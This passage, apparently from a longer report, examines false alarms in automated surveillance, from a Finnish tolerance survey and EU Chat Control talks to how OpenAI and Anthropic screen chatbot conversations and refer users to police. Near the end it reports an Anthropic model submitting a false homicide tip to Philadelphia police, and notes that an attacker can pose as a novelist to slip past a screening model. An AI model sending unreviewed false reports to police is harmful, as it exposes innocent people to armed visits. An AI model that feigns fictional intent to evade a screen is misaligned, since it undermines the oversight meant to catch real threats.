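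The Wikipedia figures are stronger evidence than the PEN survey because they record what people did. The survey relied on what writers reported, and those who worried about surveillance may have been more likely to respond. Neither study tests Posner's claim directly. Snowden had revealed that machines scanned data and that analysts could search what was stored, so Wikipedia readers may have feared a human analyst rather than a computer. They may also have feared a false alarm. Someone who avoids an article about car bombs because software might mistake curiosity for planning is harmed by false positives even if the software never flags them.

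### How many false alarms Finns would accept

Wernick and colleagues tried to measure how many false positives the public would tolerate. In April 2023 a market-research company surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults, about half of them about air travel and half about travel by sea. Each respondent read about a group of 200 passengers, some of whom software had flagged as possible criminals. The number of false alarms varied at random from 1 to 30, and the number of real criminals from 0 to 4. Respondents then chose whether to prioritize identifying criminals, even if it meant more false alarms, or protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if it meant fewer alerts about real threats.

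The researchers used each choice to set a limit. If someone saw ten false alarms and chose security, they assumed that the number this person would accept was above ten. If the person chose privacy, they assumed it was below ten. They combined all the answers in a statistical model to estimate the acceptable number, and divided it by 200:

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel | 11.4% | 14.7% | 12.9% |
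| Sea travel | 9.7% | 12.5% | 11.1% |

The tolerated rates for men and women together are 12.9 per cent for air travel and 11.1 per cent for sea travel. The paper's introduction exaggerates this difference by comparing the women's rate for air, 14.7 per cent, with the men's rate for sea, 9.7 per cent.

All these rates are far higher than those of real systems. The rate for air travel is about 150 times the share of passengers whom the German system wrongly flagged in 2025. Wernick and colleagues calculate that the air travel rate would require about 140,000 manual checks a day across the EU. The German unit handles about ten alerts per staff position per working day, so at that pace the checks would require some 14,000 reviewers.

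The results surprised the researchers, who gave several reasons for caution. Finns have unusually high trust in the police, and people in more ethnically diverse countries might be less tolerant. Respondents may have assumed that false alarms happen to other people. The researchers also assumed in the survey that officers reviewing the alerts would always recognise an innocent passenger, and they did not ask about criminals the software missed.

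There are other reasons for doubt. Nobody saw more than 30 false alarms, so the estimate of about 26 for air travel depends heavily on how the model extends the answers beyond that range. The number of real criminals caught also made no significant difference to the answers. People who read that the software had caught nobody were about as tolerant as those who read that it had caught four, which suggests they were expressing a general preference for security rather than weighing false alarms against results.

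The survey also described a mild consequence, in which officers examined flagged passengers' personal information and then identified the innocent ones. The rates that respondents tolerated therefore apply to something close to a silent records check, and they do not show how many wrongful arrests or armed stops Finns would accept.

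## Language models and the scanning of messages

Many of the false alarms described so far happened because the software had too little information. In the SKYNET experiment, the software had records of where a journalist's phone had been but not of what he said on it. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read the messages themselves and take account of their context, at very little cost.

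If 300 million people each sent 50 messages a day, and a person needed five seconds to read one, reading them all would take about 2.6 million people working eight-hour days. If software could read 1,000 messages for a cent, the same job would cost $150,000 a day. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a shortage of readers may no longer limit what an agency or a company can screen. Cheap automated reading also weakens the argument that false alarms waste investigators' time, because software can now do some of the checking, though not necessarily well.

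### Matching, classifying and reading in context

Software can scan content in three main ways, which differ greatly in how often they raise false alarms.

Matching known files works like a watchlist. The software reduces each image to a short code called a hash and compares it with the hashes of images already confirmed as illegal. Some hashes change completely if a single pixel changes, so false matches are extremely rare, but the software misses even a slightly cropped copy. Engineers design others to stay nearly the same after cropping or compression, so the software finds more copies but occasionally matches two unrelated pictures. As with number plates, the list can also be wrong, and a legal image on it will set off an alert every time someone sends it.

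A classifier learns from labelled examples to recognise new illegal images or messages. Child abuse images are common enough to provide many examples, so the shortage of past cases is less severe than for terrorism. But a parent's photograph of a child in the bath may look much like an illegal image.

A language model can consider an item's context. If the parent sent the photograph to a doctor and described a rash, a model that reads the conversation could recognise an innocent explanation that an image classifier would miss.

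The table shows how much the method could matter for a service that carries a billion images a day, 1,000 of them illegal. All the error rates are hypothetical. In the last row, the language model reads only the images the classifier has flagged, and it keeps the flag on 90 per cent of the illegal ones and 5 per cent of the innocent ones.

| Method | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
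|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, if all 1,000 are known images | 95% | 1 in 100 million | 950 | 10 | 99% |
| Classifier | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Classifier, then language model | 81% | 1 in 200,000 | 810 | 5,000 | 14% |

The language model removes 95,000 false alarms a day in this example, but most of the remaining alerts are still false.

### Private messages in the European Union

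Since 2022, the European Union has been negotiating a permanent law, widely known as Chat Control, on scanning for child sexual abuse. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes where the talks stood in late November. The negotiators disagree about which scanning methods message services may use. They distinguish between known material, new material and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending sexual abuse.

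| Position | Known material | New material | Grooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least nine member states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several other member states | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some other member states | Yes | No | No |
| European Parliament | Only for specific users, with advance approval | No | No |

These are the Parliament's positions as the Irish presidency of the Council described them, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November. They concern voluntary scanning, in which a company chooses to check its service. The Parliament could also accept orders that compel a company to scan, if the orders target specific people and include safeguards.

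The objection about false alarms is strongest for the detection of grooming and new material. To recognise grooming, software must judge an adult's intentions, and probably both people's ages, from what they write. France and Hungary nevertheless insist that detection cover grooming. A coalition of child-rights advocates also wants a permanent legal basis for detecting it, and its members can reasonably point out that checking messages against a list of known images cannot identify a child whom someone is approaching now.

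The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection organisation, calls the technology for matching known material effective and privacy-preserving. If its false-positive rate is as low as in the table, false alarms are a weak reason to restrict it. In that case, the Parliament's demand that searches target specific users must rest mainly on the principle that a company should not search the messages of people nobody suspects.

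Some of these reports lead to no criminal case for reasons other than software error. The image may be legal in the country concerned, the sender may be a child, or someone may have forwarded an illegal image to warn others. In the last case the match is correct, but the sender is not the kind of offender the system is meant to find. The share of reports that police find not to be criminal therefore measures the whole system, including the law and the companies' reviewers, not just the software.

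The EU's rules on scanning messages have changed several times in 2026. Scanning had relied on a temporary exception to privacy law, which was due to expire on 3 April. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* reports that in March its members voted by 458 to 103 to extend the exception until August 2027. They wanted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can decode, and to forbid scanning traffic data alongside content. Talks with the member states failed. The Parliament then rejected the Commission's proposed extension by 311 votes to 228, according to a later Parliament statement, and the exception lapsed.

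Scanning continued after the derogation lapsed. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning, and blamed the EU for the legal uncertainty. The member states could not extend a law that had already expired, so the Council of the EU (2026) drafted a new regulation that repeated most of the old text, and the EU adopted it in July. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* confirms that companies may again look for grooming as well as images of abuse. The regulation excludes end-to-end encrypted messages and runs until 3 April 2028.

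Negotiators failed to agree on the permanent law in late September, which Breyer (2026), a leading opponent of the scanning, celebrated in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*. They have provisionally left encrypted messages out of this law too, and are due to meet again on 8 December. A representative of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft says that even the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning leaves it unclear whether mass scanning is proportionate.

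### How AI companies screen conversations

AI companies also scan what people write to their chatbots. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company uses classifiers, hash-matching, blocklists and "reasoning models", which are language models that work through a problem before answering, to scan conversations for signs of harmful activity. Trained staff then review each flagged conversation in context, along with the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the alert, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

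OpenAI reports far more cases of suspected child abuse than of threatened violence. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, it made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, to the CyberTipline, an American clearing house for suspected child exploitation. In the third quarter it made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence, or about two a day. One likely reason is that possessing an abuse image is itself a crime, whereas a violent conversation usually matters only as a clue to what the user will do next.

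Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has a similar system. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from Florida. On 26 September 2026, a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Investigators said Anthropic's software looks for key phrases and threatening content. The software passed her messages to human reviewers, who told the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and court records list a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary".

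Whether this alert was a false positive depends on what the system is meant to detect. If it is meant to detect people who will attack the sheriff's office, nobody yet knows whether the alert was false. Florida law makes it a crime to send a written threat of a mass shooting, so the alert could lead to a conviction even if she never meant to hurt anyone. A company that counted such a conviction as a success would overstate how well its system predicts violence.

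In another case, from August, Anthropic reported a user who claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and to have the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, says the man told a newspaper that he was joking. The police neither detained nor charged him. He may still have been dangerous, but the case shows how hard it is to tell from the text of a threat whether its author is serious.

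### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed five students and one other person at a school before committing suicide. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. In June 2025 the company's software flagged the account, and human reviewers considered whether to tell the police. They found a violation of the company's rules but no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI closed the account and did not refer it to the police. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

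The software had therefore flagged a future killer, and the human reviewers decided against a referral. Reviewers' mistakes of this kind rarely become public, because nobody investigates most of the people they clear. But the reviewers may not have misapplied their rule. No attack followed for eight months, so they may have been right that none was imminent. In that case the rule was at fault, because it did not cover people who might act much later.

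*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations by some people involved that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia has also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI's leaders have apologised for not notifying the authorities.

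To judge a rule that would have made OpenAI report the account, we also need to know how many other users it would have caught. Suppose that for every banned user who later attacks someone, OpenAI bans 1,000 others whose conversations were equally alarming but who never attack anyone. Reporting them all might be worthwhile if the police made only a quick check, but not if they arrested everyone.

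### Why the threshold falls

OpenAI has since made its rule less strict. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will make a referral, and that under the new criteria it would report the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised to review the thresholds of the automated systems periodically.

OpenAI had apparently begun to loosen its criteria for referrals before the shooting, which greatly increased the pressure to go further. An earlier company statement, quoted by Al-Sibai in Futurism, had limited referrals to "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, which she wrote 16 days after the attack.

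A simple model shows why such pressure lowers thresholds. Write *p* for the chance that a user will attack someone, *L* for what the company loses if it fails to report an attacker, and *c* for what it loses if it reports an innocent person. The company does better to make a referral if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

which means that *p* must be greater than *c* ÷ (*c* + *L*). If a missed attacker costs the company 100 times as much as a wrongful referral, it will report anyone with more than about a 1 per cent chance of attacking. If lawsuits and bad publicity raise the ratio to 10,000, it will report anyone with more than about a 0.01 per cent chance.

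The model leaves out most of the harm from false alarms, and the company might too. The police pay for the investigation, and the user is harmed by being investigated. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore make more referrals than is best for society. Its main reason for restraint is that customers may leave if they feel watched. Al-Sibai reports that people were "incensed" to learn that OpenAI might report conversations to the police.

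*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how that number compares with earlier quarters, so the number doesn't show whether the new criteria increased referrals. OpenAI also didn't say how many referrals concerned threats against particular people or led to charges. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, a number chosen for illustration, 200 wrongful referrals would amount to one user in 2.5 million. The share of innocent users whom OpenAI reports is therefore probably very small. But as with the number of phone identifiers that the NSA passed to the FBI, that small share doesn't show how many of the referrals were correct.

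OpenAI says that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". One of the two news reports it cited concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. They held him for 54 days and released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man wrote and not ChatGPT's replies.

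If the lawyer is right, the police lacked context that OpenAI's reviewers could see. The chatbot's replies can matter a great deal, for example if it had suggested a violent story and the user was continuing it. The case may still prove successful, but an arrest and 54 days in custody do not show that there was a plot.

OpenAI plans to publish a safety report in early 2027 and every six months after that. According to Rijo, the company has not promised to include the number of referrals by country or what came of them. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which police found a credible threat. OpenAI could also ask independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample of the flagged conversations it did not refer, to estimate how many it should have referred.

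OpenAI is also introducing measures that do not depend on identifying dangerous users. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and will give users OpenAI believes are under 18 less practical information about weapons. Nobody is wrongly accused under these measures, but they restrict many people with innocent questions.

### What a better reader can and cannot fix

Language models could greatly reduce the false alarms that come from misreading a message. A filter that looks for key phrases might flag someone who writes "I'll kill him if he's late again", whereas a model that interprets the message in context would classify it as annoyance with a friend.

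Other false alarms arise because the text doesn't show whether the writer will carry out the threat. Suppose 10,000 people write almost the same angry message about shooting their colleagues, and one of them will do it. Even a model that understood every word perfectly could not tell from the messages which one. If it flagged them all, its precision would be 0.01 per cent, and if it flagged none, it would miss the attacker. To do better, it would need more information, such as the writers' other conversations or whether they had bought guns.

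This limits what models can achieve, though nobody knows how close they already are to that limit. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot "reliably" tell whether a conversation is purely hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. He gave the examples of a novelist asking how a murder plot might unfold and a graduate student studying dangerous pathogens to reduce their risks. A system with a low threshold might flag both.

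More context would often clear a wrongly flagged novelist, but an attacker can supply the same context. Someone who begins by saying that he is writing a thriller may get past a model that treats such claims as evidence of innocence. If the operator reduces the weight given to these claims, real novelists will set off more alerts.

A language model that checks another filter's alerts reads the same words as that filter, so their errors may be correlated, as in other kinds of staged screening. If a fictional murder scene sets off a keyword filter, the language model may also flag it, and perhaps a tired human reviewer will too.

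The police can often correct such mistakes by checking other information, such as weapons purchases or earlier threats. But a false alarm can do serious harm once it reaches the police, because a records search may lead to a visit by armed officers. Companies can reduce this risk by telling the police how uncertain they are and by passing on the whole conversation.

The risk would increase if companies let software contact the police without human review. Al Jazeera reported in October 2026 that an Anthropic model had submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. One tip shows that such mistakes can reach the police, but not how common they are.

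### Objections to surveillance that makes few mistakes

Critics who object to message scanning because of false alarms could not use that argument against software that made almost no mistakes. Yet many people would find a government that could accurately read everyone's messages more frightening than one that often misread them.

The cost of surveillance has long limited what governments can do. A state that needs millions of people to read everyone's conversations has to choose whom to watch. Laws against criticising the ruler are hard to enforce if most people criticise him in private. A state with cheap and accurate software could enforce such laws against nearly everyone. Citizens would then have only the state's laws and self-restraint to protect them.

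Software can pose this danger without being able to predict terrorism. Opinions are much easier to detect, partly because they are more common and people state them openly. Suppose a government applies a language model with a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent to 300 million people.

| What the government looks for | Number of people | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
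|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists | 3,000 | 2,850 | 15 million | 0.02% |
| People who want the president removed | 90 million | 85.5 million | 10.5 million | 89% |

As Rudmin argued of mass surveillance in 2006, the same software would be nearly useless for identifying terrorists but very effective for identifying political opponents. Language models make his point more pressing because they can recognise an opinion expressed without obvious keywords. Greater accuracy would only worsen the injustice in a place like Xinjiang.

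Defenders of scanning may reply that the law can replace the limits that technology removes. A legislature can require a judge's approval for each search, restrict the purposes of scanning and order agencies to delete whatever falls outside them. The European Parliament's proposal to scan only for known material, and only among specific users, is an attempt to set such limits. The European Court of Human Rights likewise allowed bulk interception only with independent safeguards.

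Legal limits on scanning are useful but less durable than practical ones, since a new government can repeal a law much faster than it could hire millions of readers. They also work only if people obey them. When the EU's legal basis for scanning lapsed in April 2026, four of the largest companies said they would keep scanning. Their purpose was to protect children, which many people would support, but the episode shows that a legal limit may not stop scanning that is already technically easy.

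End-to-end encryption limits scanning, because a company that cannot read a message cannot scan it on its servers. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking messages on the sender's or recipient's device. In a 2021 paper, a group of cryptography and security researchers argued that this amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. Their objection would apply even if the software never made a mistake, because software that matches abuse images against a list could match political leaflets just as accurately if a government added them to the list.

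Without accurate surveillance, dissidents are harder to monitor, but so are people who abuse children or plan attacks, and their victims have a strong claim to protection. Jenin Younes, an American civil-liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing AI companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far for me". But she found it hard to dismiss the worry that AI gives people information that could help them commit mass killings.

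The objection based on state power is therefore strongest against scanning everyone for whatever a government chooses. It is weaker against searching for a few known illegal images, or reading a suspect's messages with a judge's approval, because the authorities cannot easily use either to monitor the whole population's opinions. False alarms are still a good reason to reject an inaccurate system, but people who object to such broad surveillance need to defend privacy and limits on power directly.
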